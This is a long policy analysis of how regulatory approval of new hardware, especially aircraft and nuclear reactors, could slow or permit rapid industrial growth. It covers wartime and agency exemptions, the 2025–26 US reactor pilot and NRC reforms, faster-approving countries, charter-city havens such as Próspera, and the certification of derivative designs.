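The FAA doesn't certify military aircraft, and aircraft that public agencies operate for work such as firefighting generally don't need a type certificate either. These exemptions are permanent, but they don't always save time, because the armed forces review their own aircraft and can be just as slow. The F-35 fighter first flew in 2006, but the US Marine Corps didn't declare it ready for combat until 2015.

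A country at war can build and deploy new hardware much faster. American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft between 1940 and 1945, many of them to new designs. The B-29 bomber first flew in September 1942 and was in combat by June 1944. The safety record was terrible by civilian standards. A B-29 prototype crashed in Seattle in 1943 and killed about 30 people, many of them on the ground, and around 15,000 airmen died in accidents inside the United States during the war. Hurried training caused many of those deaths, so they can't all be blamed on untested designs.

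The wartime exemption did not cover civilian use. Owners of surplus bombers could get a limited civil certificate, but it barred them from carrying paying passengers.

When the FAA doesn't certify an aircraft, responsibility for its safety can fall to the agency that hires it, as happened with firefighting aircraft. In 2002 the wings of two old air tankers broke off in flight, killing five people. Federal accident investigators concluded that the Forest Service was responsible for the safety of the tankers it hired. In 2004 the government cancelled its contracts for 33 tankers because it had no reliable way to tell whether they were fit to fly.

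Reactors have a similar exemption. The law that requires an NRC licence excludes the Energy Department and its contractors, and the President can exempt the armed forces and their contractors (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The US Navy has run reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident, but an accident at the Army's SL-1, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators in 1961. Since 1974, a government demonstration reactor that supplies a utility's grid has needed an NRC licence, so the exemption covers testing and military use but not ordinary power stations.

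### Executive Order 14300 and the reactor pilot

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor of any type, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. It also tells the agency to cut staff, according to a summary of *Executive Order 14300* (2025). The order enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect, so a late review would cost the agency money (White House, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

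These deadlines are ambitious by the NRC's standards, since Kemmerer's construction permit alone took two years. They would still be slow for an industrial explosion, in which the economy could nearly triple in 18 months.

POWER Magazine reported that, a year after the order, the NRC credited it with speeding up work on existing plants, including 18 licence renewals and a review of the Robinson plant that took less than 12 months. The agency had known these reactors for decades, so the renewals are weak evidence of how quickly it would review new designs.

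A second order, signed the same day, created a pilot programme at the Energy Department. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025), at least three reactors would be built under contract to the department, outside the national laboratories. The goal was for them to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. Because these reactors would operate for the department, they needed its authorisation instead of an NRC licence.

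| Reactor | Developer | Criticality | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 2026 | Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |

The government met its target of three reactors by the deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) declared success after Unity ran, and a second Department of Energy announcement (2026) reported that Aalo-X followed on the last day, eight months after its developer broke ground. But the government missed the White House's original goal of running the reactors outside the national laboratories, because three of the four ran at one. Unity also belonged to a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, though the original pilot reached three reactors without it.

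All four were zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction produces almost no heat. *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes Ward 250, which the US Air Force had flown to Utah, this way, and the Department of Energy describes Mark-0 the same way. Such a test checks the engineers' calculations about fuel and neutrons, but not whether the cooling works, how the materials age or whether the plant can generate electricity. *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) accordingly calls Aalo's unit a "Critical Test Reactor".

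The pilot is impressive evidence that small companies can build and start new reactors in about a year when a willing agency authorises them. But it produced four test units and no useful power. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) reported in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* that experts think it could be years before enough small reactors exist to supply much electricity.

### The rule of October 2026

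A company that wants to sell power from one of these designs still needs an NRC licence. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), this was the first major change to the reactor regulations completed under the executive order.

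Until then, the developer of a novel reactor could show that its safety features worked either by combining analysis, tests and experience or by testing a prototype. In April, the NRC (2026) proposed a third way, which was to rely on an earlier government authorisation together with a successful demonstration. The final version puts this option in a separate paragraph and requires applicants to explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies the existing requirement. This looks slightly stricter than the proposal, perhaps in response to the 136 public comments.

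Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement that applies to them and match the earlier evidence to each one. If the commercial plant differs from the demonstration in its design, site, hazards or safety assumptions, they must show that the changed version also complies. Applicants who use the NRC's newer licensing framework must also consider the full range of conditions during the plant's life and how its parts affect one another.

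The zero-power results from the four pilot reactors would provide only a small part of the safety evidence a developer needs. A developer could cite them to show how the core behaves, but would need other evidence that the reactor stays cool at full power and after an emergency shutdown. The Energy Department's safety analyses might help more than the tests. A later demonstration at full power would help even more, but would take longer to build and run.

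The executive order instructed the NRC to consider only new risks, not those the other departments had already addressed. The NRC expects to avoid repeating reviews of the same scope, but in April it could not usefully estimate the savings. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the rule was "not a shortcut" and that the NRC might look harder than the other departments at the consequences of severe accidents (Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026)). The NRC issued guidance on 23 November, but it is voluntary and covers only selected areas (Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026)). There is not yet evidence from any commercial reactor of how much time the new route saves.

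The NRC proposed larger changes that spring and summer. One, from May, would create a separate framework for "high-volume licensing" of microreactors, which are small enough for a factory to make in quantity. The NRC (2026) chose not to base it on the combined licence, partly because the hearing on the checks made after construction could lengthen the process. That choice is sensible for growth, which suffers most from waits after construction. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports a 553-page proposal in July to rewrite reactor licensing, and *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* (Patel, 2026) reports a June proposal on nuclear materials.

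In July the NRC also proposed to drop the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead. A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings under the order and asked whether anyone had assessed their combined effect on safety. The combined effect matters because a change that looks harmless alone may remove a safeguard that another change relies on.

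### The dispute over the NRC's independence

Critics say the government has sped up approvals partly by weakening the people who could refuse them. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in June 2025 and that the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules. According to records seen by ProPublica, Seth Cohen, a lawyer who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do".

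The Supreme Court then strengthened the President's position by holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026) that Congress cannot protect the heads of most independent agencies from being fired at will. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely unless others compensate. The NRC must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, and courts can overturn a licence that breaks the law. Insurers can also charge careless operators more. But courts usually act after the decision, and judges are poorly placed to assess a new cooling system.

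Staffing is a separate complaint. According to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the NRC's staff shrank by about 500 in two years, mostly because of voluntary retirements. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* puts the workforce before the departures at roughly 2,800. A 2024 law gave the agency new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither and had only awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people.

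The NRC has nonetheless issued permits faster, so the losses have not yet produced an obvious backlog. That may change as more applications arrive. ProPublica reported that the agency expected more than two dozen applications for small and advanced reactors in the coming years, compared with the three construction permits it granted for such reactors in 2026. An agency with too few reviewers can meet a deadline only by automating work, checking less or turning weak applications away.

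The government denies that it has compromised safety. The White House told ProPublica that commissioners can be fired like any other presidential appointees, and the Energy Department said it was committed to the highest safety standards. Nieh told Congress in April that his agency was not under attack (Portuondo (2026), in *‘Not under attack’*). In June he defended its autonomy and argued that soaring demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

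Some supporters of nuclear power take a middle position. Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, argues that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this isn't necessarily a problem. Participants in a February 2026 discussion, summarised in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, worried that people who stopped trusting the regulator might stop supporting reactors. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the industry, told Reuters that the NRC's procedures were far more rigorous and transparent than those of the two departments.

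The dispute matters for growth forecasts whichever side is right about safety. People who expect certification to slow growth assume that cautious officials can resist political pressure. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2024, because a US president can now remove the leaders of the nuclear regulator. But the technical staff still have to do the work, and the law they apply has changed much less.

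### From a few exemptions to a whole industry

An industrial explosion would eventually need approval for many new products at once, produced in large numbers and mostly for commercial use. None of the precedents combines all of these features.

| Exemption | Designs | Amount | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilators, 2020 | Mostly familiar | Nearly 200,000 ordered | Hospitals |
| German gas terminals | Existing ships | A handful | Energy companies |
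| Border barriers | Ordinary steel and concrete | Hundreds of miles | Federal government |
| Emergency power orders | Existing plants | A few plants | Utilities |
| US military aircraft, 1940–45 | Many new | About 300,000 | Armed forces |
| Pilot reactors, 2026 | New | Four | Developers working for the Energy Department |

The list also over-represents waivers that governments granted, because these leave a law, a product and usually a press release, whereas a request that officials quietly refused may leave no record. These cases therefore do not show that governments usually grant waivers.

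Many exemptions also move the review to another office without abolishing it. The Energy Department had to judge the pilot reactors itself, with a nuclear office that had lost about a third of its staff, according to a count ProPublica cites. The department gave each of roughly a dozen companies its own team to help with the bureaucracy, which would be hard to do for 1,200 companies.

The form of the waiver matters as much as the government's willingness to grant one. The FDA had to consider each ventilator model, so a surge of new products could have overwhelmed it as it would an ordinary regulator. The border law lets one official suspend dozens of statutes for a whole stretch of construction with a single notice. A robot zone like the ones Alexander suggests would need something closer to the border law, extended to machines. In the cases covered here, no democracy has passed such a law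 in peacetime for hazardous commercial products.

This gap matters less for growth at the start, when robot factories could mostly copy existing products. A government might have to waive the rules for only a few products, such as one reactor design or one type of pilotless cargo aircraft. The precedents make an exemption of that size quite plausible.

### Military rivalry as a motive

People who expect exemptions to spread can reply that a frightened government would do more than peacetime cases suggest. Their best example is wartime aircraft production, in which new designs were built in enormous numbers. The wartime reactor programme is even closer to the present case. In December 1942, scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, at a power of about half a watt. The first full-scale reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, started up less than 22 months later, in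 September 1944.

The companies in the Energy Department's pilot now face the same step, from a chain reaction that produces almost no heat to a working reactor. At Hanford, the government owned the plant, bought everything it made and answered to no outside regulator. It also released radioactive material into the air and the Columbia River, and cleaning up the site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that feared losing an industrial race might accept such costs again, particularly if it didn't have to pay them until decades later.

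A government could also classify much of an industrial explosion as military. Robots, chips and electricity all have uses in war, and the President can already exempt military reactors and their contractors from NRC licensing. In another order, signed in May 2025, Trump told the Energy Department to designate AI data centres linked to its sites as critical defence facilities. If a government did the same for robot factories, exemptions written for the armed forces might cover a large part of the production loop without any new law. Goods for ordinary customers would be harder to include, as the owners of surplus bombers found.

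Rivalry gives a government a reason to hurry, but officials still have to issue the approvals. The US administration had strong reasons to move quickly in 2025, including demand from AI data centres and competition with China, and it faced little effective opposition. Seventeen months after the orders, it had four zero-power tests and one completed major reactor rule, and none of the pilot designs had a commercial licence. This record is a useful guide to what determined political pressure achieves in peacetime, though a government that expected to lose a war would probably have gone faster.

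## Countries that approve faster

Some countries let people use new hardware years before others do. China certified a pilotless passenger aircraft in under three years, and Rwanda had routine drone deliveries two and a half years before the FAA certified its first drone-delivery airline. But no country is fast at everything. China took longer to certify its C919 airliner than the FAA took with the Boeing 787, and its lead in nuclear power comes at least as much from building quickly as from approving quickly.

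### The same reactors in different countries

Companies have built three large reactor designs both in China and elsewhere, which allows a fairer comparison than national averages. Each date range starts with the first main concrete and ends with the start of regular operation.

| Design | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | Sanmen 1, April 2009 to September 2018 (9 years 5 months) | Vogtle 3, United States, March 2013 to July 2023 (10 years 4 months) |
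| EPR | Taishan 1, November 2009 to December 2018 (9 years 1 month) | Olkiluoto 3, Finland, August 2005 to April 2023 (17 years 8 months) |
| Hualong One | Fuqing 5, May 2015 to January 2021 (5 years 8 months) | Karachi 2, Pakistan, August 2015 to May 2021 (5 years 9 months) |

Faster approval helped China start building the AP1000 reactor almost four years before the United States, though construction itself took only 11 months less. China used the original 2006 design, while the American plant, Vogtle, waited for a revised version that Westinghouse had strengthened partly to meet a 2009 American rule on aircraft crashes.

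Licensing accounts for very little of the delay in building EPR nuclear reactors. Finland's government granted the construction licence for Olkiluoto 3, an EPR, in February 2005, 13 months after the application, but the builders then took more than 17 years. They had started before the detailed design was ready, and inspectors kept finding faults that needed correcting, so some of the construction delay was regulatory too.

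Pakistan's Hualong One took almost exactly as long as the first Chinese one, under a different regulator but with the same state-owned Chinese builder. This suggests the builder's experience and financing matter a great deal. State ownership alone isn't enough. The French state controlled the company that built an EPR at Flamanville, which took 17 years to deliver its first power.

China's larger advantage is that its state companies use cheap loans to build the reactors the government approves. Its cabinet approved about ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025. The NRC issued combined licences for 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and American companies have finished two of them. A country with instant approval would gain little if its companies didn't build most of the reactors it approved.

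Even China is slow with unfamiliar designs. The two small gas-cooled reactors it built at Shidao Bay took 11 years from first concrete to commercial operation in December 2023. They are of the same general type as those planned for Long Mott in Texas.

### A pilotless aircraft and a delivery drone

The Guangzhou company EHang makes the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft that flies without a pilot. The Economist's *China approves the world's first flying taxi* compares it to a scaled-up consumer drone with a passenger bubble on top. China's aviation regulator accepted EHang's application for a type certificate on 19 January 2021, according to a working paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The regulator issued the certificate on 13 October 2023, two years and nine months later.

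China's aviation regulator had no suitable rules when it began reviewing EHang's aircraft. AIN's *China Issues World’s First eVTOL Aircraft Type Certificate* (2023) reports that the regulator published special conditions for the aircraft in February 2022, a year into the review, and gave EHang wide freedom to run test flights in many places, some with passengers. It had chosen EHang as a pilot company for this kind of certification in 2018, according to 50skyshades' *EHang announces progress in EH216-S type certification process*. Counted from then, the process took about five years, the low end of the FAA's range for a new aircraft type.

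The nearest American comparison is Joby Aviation, which applied to the FAA in November 2018 to certify an electric air taxi that carries a pilot and four passengers. The FAA published its final airworthiness criteria for that aircraft in March 2024, five months after China issued EHang's certificate, and Joby still had no type certificate at the end of 2025. Joby's aircraft is bigger and flies much farther, so the FAA had more to check in some respects, but it didn't have to decide whether passengers could safely fly without a pilot.

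After receiving its type certificate, EHang still needed certificates for its production line and for individual aircraft, as 50skyshades' *EHang continues to promote operations and commercial deployment of EH216-S* explains. It got the production certificate in April 2024, and the first operators received permission for paid flights in March 2025. The process from application to paid flights took a little over four years.

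China's regulator does not seem to be fast in general. COMAC applied for certification of its C919 airliner in December 2010 and received it in September 2022, almost 12 years later. COMAC was inexperienced and much of that time went into engineering, but the same is true of most companies that would build new hardware in a country with faster approval. EHang probably got its certificate faster because its aircraft was small and the government wanted to lead a new industry.

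Rwanda is a small country that moved first on drone delivery. The American company Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan clinics by drone in October 2016, two and a half years before the FAA certified its first drone-delivery airline, Wing, in April 2019. The Rwandan government was the customer. The benefits were large because the roads were slow, and the risks were small because few other aircraft flew at low altitude. The FAA certified Zipline in June 2022.

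Zipline kept designing and making its drones in California and sent them to Rwanda. Rwanda got the deliveries, and Zipline gained experience flying there. By the time the FAA certified the company, it had more than five years of regular flights to learn from. A country that approves hardware faster can therefore speed up approval elsewhere without attracting much production.

### What a haven can and cannot export

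A haven could sell steel, solar panels, chips and factory robots abroad with little product approval. China already sells such goods on a huge scale. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes Chinese firms as competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy, commercial drones and high-speed rail, and as closing the gap in industrial robotics. These firms succeeded mainly through scale, low costs and state support, so their success shows that production moves between countries but is poor evidence that design approval causes the move.

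Aircraft and reactors also have to satisfy regulators in the buyer's country. British regulators began reviewing the Hualong One in January 2017 and accepted it in February 2022, a year after Fuqing 5, a Hualong One in China, entered commercial operation. Nobody has built one in Britain. European regulators said in 2025 that approving the C919 might take another three to six years, although Chinese airlines had been flying it with passengers since 2023.

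A country that approves a reactor early can't export it to buyers whose regulators haven't approved it, but it can use the reactor's electricity to make aluminium or chips and export those. The buyer's regulator would at most inspect the goods, not the reactor. Large buyers can sometimes regulate goods by how they were made, as the European Union does with its carbon charge on imported steel and aluminium, which took effect in 2026. Nothing comparable applies to goods made with power from a reactor that European regulators haven't reviewed.

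A country that approves hardware faster can expand its own industry without foreign approval. It can double its output while keeping every machine it makes. It needs exports only to pay for what it can't make, which for a small country would include many goods.

### What a small haven lacks

The United Arab Emirates, Shulman's example of a country that might say yes, has already tried to introduce an unfamiliar technology quickly. Because the Barakah nuclear plant had money and political will behind it, the country's new nuclear regulator issued a construction licence in July 2012, 19 months after receiving the application in December 2010. Korean companies built the reactors to a South Korean design. The owner announced in March 2018 that construction of the first unit was complete, but the regulator didn't license it to operate until February 2020, partly because the operators needed more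 training. The unit entered commercial operation in April 2021, almost nine years after construction began.

Robots and AI could replace many of those staff, but a small haven would still need chips to run them. American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide on data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Emirates have state support, plenty of capital and cheap electricity, which The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* lists as common explanations for their progress in AI. Few other small countries have all three, and even the Emirates need American permission to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

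The supplier problem affects large countries too. COMAC's C919 uses engines from an American-French company. The US government suspended licences to sell engine technology to COMAC in May 2025 and lifted the suspension in July. If the suspension had continued, the C919's type certificate would have been of little use once COMAC ran out of engines.

A territory that offers faster approval also needs security. If it were small and full of valuable factories, it would attract interest from larger neighbours, and any country that protected it could set conditions for doing so, including rules about the hardware. Even without a foreign threat, the national government might decide to end the faster approvals.

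### Próspera's lighter rules

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known recent attempt to attract companies with lighter regulation. Companies there could follow the rules of one of several dozen countries or propose their own, provided they had insurance. The zone attracted various small firms and some clinics offering experimental treatments, but no manufacturer of reactors or aircraft. Its investors did plan an industrial hub for exports, according to Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025).

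The zone was slow to start. Honduras changed its constitution in 2011 to allow an earlier version of these zones, but the Supreme Court struck down the change in October 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges, amended the constitution again in January 2013 and passed a detailed law later that year. The first zone opened almost seven years after the law passed, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a left-wing account that strongly opposes the zones but gives the dates of the decrees.

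Honduras's lighter rules were on firm legal ground for only about two years. A new left-wing government repealed the law in 2022, although Congress never completed the matching constitutional change. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the self-governing zones unconstitutional, even though their concessions were supposed to last 50 years, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). The court held that the framework had been void from the start, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* notes. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional* attributes both the earlier approval and the reversal to which party had chosen the judges.

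A retroactive ruling would be especially dangerous for a manufacturer, because a machine's approval is worthless if the body that issued it never legally existed. An insurer or a foreign customer might refuse to rely on the approval even before a court decides. Próspera itself warns residents and businesses that they risk expropriation, violence and damage to property.

The investors are seeking compensation from Honduras through the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts the dispute at $10.8 billion, but Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reports that the investors now want $1.6 billion. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to decide its jurisdiction separately from the rest of the case. A large award might make other governments more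 careful about creating or cancelling a zone.

Próspera continues to operate in some form. In June 2026, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it as consolidating its territory despite the court rulings. In September, Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) still called the zones legally void. That month, Honduras's anti-corruption council asked for talks on the questions the ruling had left open (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*).

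Special economic zones can succeed. China opened one in Shenzhen in 1980, and it grew from a group of towns and villages into a city of more than 17 million people. Shenzhen eased rules on foreign investment and taxes rather than on product safety, but the more important difference from the failed zone was that the national government supported it and stayed in power. A robot zone would need that kind of support until its factories had paid for themselves.

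### How quickly a gap would open

Suppose two economies start at the same size and grow at the rates calculated earlier. The first has no delay and grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, while the second has a five-year wait on all capital and grows at 0.24. After five years the first is 55 times its original size and the second 3.3 times, so the first is about 16 times as large as the second.

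That is close to a worst case, because no country makes all its capital wait for approval. If 10% of capital waited, the slower economy would grow at 0.44 and the gap after five years would be sixfold. If 1% waited, the gap would be a little over twofold. The strict country would also have time to react. In the sixteenfold case, its rival would be twice its size after 15 months, long before the first five-year approval had finished.

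Even a twofold gap in GDP could be serious. In a podcast that Forethought (2026) released in January, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure presumably comes from past growth, since countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. The comparison is loose, because a country can have twice as many factories as its rival and still make the same weapons.

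Davidson and MacAskill also argue that authoritarian regimes "might have a structural advantage" in an industrial explosion. An authoritarian government can more easily hold down consumption to pay for factories, clear land over local objections and overrule a regulator. The cases above suggest that these advantages matter more for sites and finance than for design approval. Finland, a democracy, licensed a reactor in 13 months, while China took almost 12 years to certify an airliner.

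Rockets are another case where a democracy moved quickly. The FAA licenses launches to protect people on the ground but doesn't certify a rocket the way it certifies an airliner, and American companies dominate the launch business. In Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

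### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson considers a more extreme outcome in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, an early lead widens by itself. He uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

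Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the leading country in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. No country makes every essential product, but he thinks a leader might accept a brief but steep loss of output to become independent, or threaten to do so to get better terms of trade.

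He considers copying the most serious objection. Other countries can buy a new robot, take it apart and build their own, which is much easier than inventing it. He also expects much of the manufacturing to happen outside the leading AI country from the start. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in existing German factories, and the new robots would then belong to German industry. He tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

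Copying a haven's products would help less when they need certification. A country could use a copy of the haven's factory robot almost at once, because such robots need little approval, but it would have to wait for its own regulator before using a copy of the haven's reactor. A country's strict approval rules would thus help keep it behind the leader, though only in the few products that need public approval.

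A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* goes further than Davidson and thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start in AI and faced no military attack or very strong trade embargo. The second condition excludes most of the threats a small haven would have to fear.

### What other states could do about a haven

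Regulators watch one another, so a difference in strictness may not last. After the second crash of a 737-8 in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, and the FAA followed within three days. Learning from one another can also speed up approval. Canada took 29 months to license construction of a boiling-water reactor of the design planned for Clinch River. The NRC, which had worked with the Canadians on the design since 2022, then approved its first construction permit for it in 16 months. Part of the difference came from the early site permit, but shared analysis probably helped. Stricter countries can also use a haven's safety evidence if it is good, which shrinks the haven's lead.

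Countries that approve faster also become stricter after accidents, sometimes even accidents in other countries. China stopped approving new nuclear plants in March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and didn't resume until October 2012. In 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, China tightened its rules on advertising such systems and updating their software. In an economy that doubled every year, a pause as long as the one after Fukushima would prevent one and a half doublings if it covered everything essential to growth.

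Large states can also keep a haven's products out. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped certifying the radios of new foreign-made drone models, apart from some later exemptions. This effectively closed the American market to those models without any finding on whether they were safe to fly. Such a ban would cost a haven export income, but it couldn't stop robots already inside the haven from building more robots. Refusing to sell the haven chips or machine tools would do more to slow that production, although, judging by Britain's old bans on machinery exports, people eventually find ways around such controls.

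Countries could instead agree on common limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when each nation drops its AI rules to get ahead, all of them become more vulnerable. The paper is about AI rather than hardware approval. Its argument applies best to machines whose accidents or weapons cross borders, and less well to a badly built factory, which mostly endangers the people near it. Davidson and Parrack discuss a possible grand bargain between the United States and China, which together have enough industry and control over chips to enforce a limit on most small havens. If either country refused, it would become a haven itself, with nearly all the suppliers, power and engineers that Roatán lacks.

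## Improved versions of approved designs

Manufacturers mostly improve airliners by changing models that already have a type certificate. Since the start of 2011 the FAA has certified eight main passenger models from Boeing, all but the 787-8 by amending an existing certificate. The newest of the eight, the 737-10, shares a certificate with the first 737, which dates from 1967.

Derivatives take three to five years to certify, compared with five to nine for new designs, and are much cheaper to develop. Airbus expected to spend a little over €1 billion on the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines and wingtips, and about €11 billion on the all-new A350. The A320neo took five years from launch to certificate, and the A350 took almost eight. Airbus promised fuel savings over older aircraft of about 15% for the A320neo and 25% for the A350. The derivative offered more than half the percentage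 saving for about a tenth of the money, though engine makers also spent billions of their own.

### The changed-product rule

A US regulation, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which safety rules a modified aircraft has to meet. People in the industry call it the changed-product rule. Its current text is in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Together with a neighbouring section, it works roughly like this:

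1. The FAA considers whether the aircraft needs a new type certificate. According to the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, it does if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to check compliance almost from scratch. Turning a four-engine aircraft into a twin would probably qualify.
2. For a smaller change, the default is that the changed parts, and any other areas the change affects, must meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies.
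3. The FAA decides whether the change is significant. It automatically is if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. Removing the pilots would presumably break those assumptions.
4. If the change isn't significant, the manufacturer may use older rules, though none older than those in the existing certificate.
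5. If the change is significant, the manufacturer may use older rules only for areas the change doesn't affect, or where the newer rule would add little to safety or be impractical.
6. Novel features need special conditions, as they would on a new type.

Small aircraft get easier terms, and some later safety requirements apply to airliners in any case.

Grandfathering lets a derivative keep to older rules after the rules for new designs have tightened. Since 2010, new airliners have needed a more modern system for alerting pilots to faults, but the FAA accepted the older system on Boeing's 737 MAX under the "impractical" exception. Boeing reportedly estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. A competitor with an all-new airliner couldn't have used that exception, so it would have had to pay for equipment that Boeing could leave out.

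Grandfathering has limits. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency tightened the rule in 2000 because small changes had accumulated into large differences from the original aircraft. The FAA now considers earlier changes along with the latest one, so a company can't easily avoid new rules by splitting a redesign into pieces. An application to change an airliner also expires after five years. A manufacturer that needs longer must apply again or accept a later application date, which can make the change subject to newer rules.

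In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026), an advisory committee recommends that the agency stop considering how much the rules have changed when it decides whether a design change is significant. The committee also says that a change in only one of design, power, thrust or weight shouldn't by itself require a new certificate. Both proposals would probably let manufacturers certify more designs as derivatives. The committee replaced one of its earlier definitions after foreign regulators warned that it might reduce the number of changes that count as significant. It also asked for a way to let the public comment on "impractical" exceptions, which might bring manufacturers more scrutiny.

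Moving abroad wouldn't help a manufacturer much. The FAA says it harmonised its 2016 guidance for applying the rule, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products*, with the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities.

### Reactors that cite an approved design

Applicants for a reactor licence also benefit from grandfathering if they cite a certified design. The NRC can impose later requirements on that design only for limited reasons, such as ensuring adequate protection of the public.

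The advantage is greatest for an exact copy. An applicant needs an exemption to change one of the most important features, and the NRC has to consider whether the loss of standardisation would reduce safety. Applicants can make smaller changes without permission if the changes meet a set of safety criteria.

Reviewing a new version of a certified design can take less time than reviewing the original. The NRC took 41 months to review NuScale's first design, which had 50-megawatt modules, and finished in August 2020. It reviewed the version with 77-megawatt modules in 22 months. But its review of the revised AP1000 took four years and seven months, nine months longer than its review of the original.

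Operators have also raised the output of existing reactors, which requires NRC approval. These increases have added about 8,000 megawatts since the 1970s, roughly the output of seven reactors the size of Vogtle 3. American companies started almost no new plants during most of that time.

### The Boeing 777X

Boeing launched the 777X in November 2013 as a derivative of the 777, with new engines and a new composite wing whose tips fold to fit airport gates. The FAA wrote special conditions for the folding tips. Thirteen years later, the aircraft is still not certified, which is already much longer than the all-new 787 took.

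The FAA authorises the certification flights in phases. The first began in July 2024, more than four years after the aircraft first flew. Boeing (2026) reported that the third began in the last quarter of 2025. A small phase for tests in natural ice followed in March, according to Boeing's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The largest remaining phase began in June. By late July, Boeing had completed a little over 55% of the certification flights and was still waiting for permission to begin tests for routes far from any airport.

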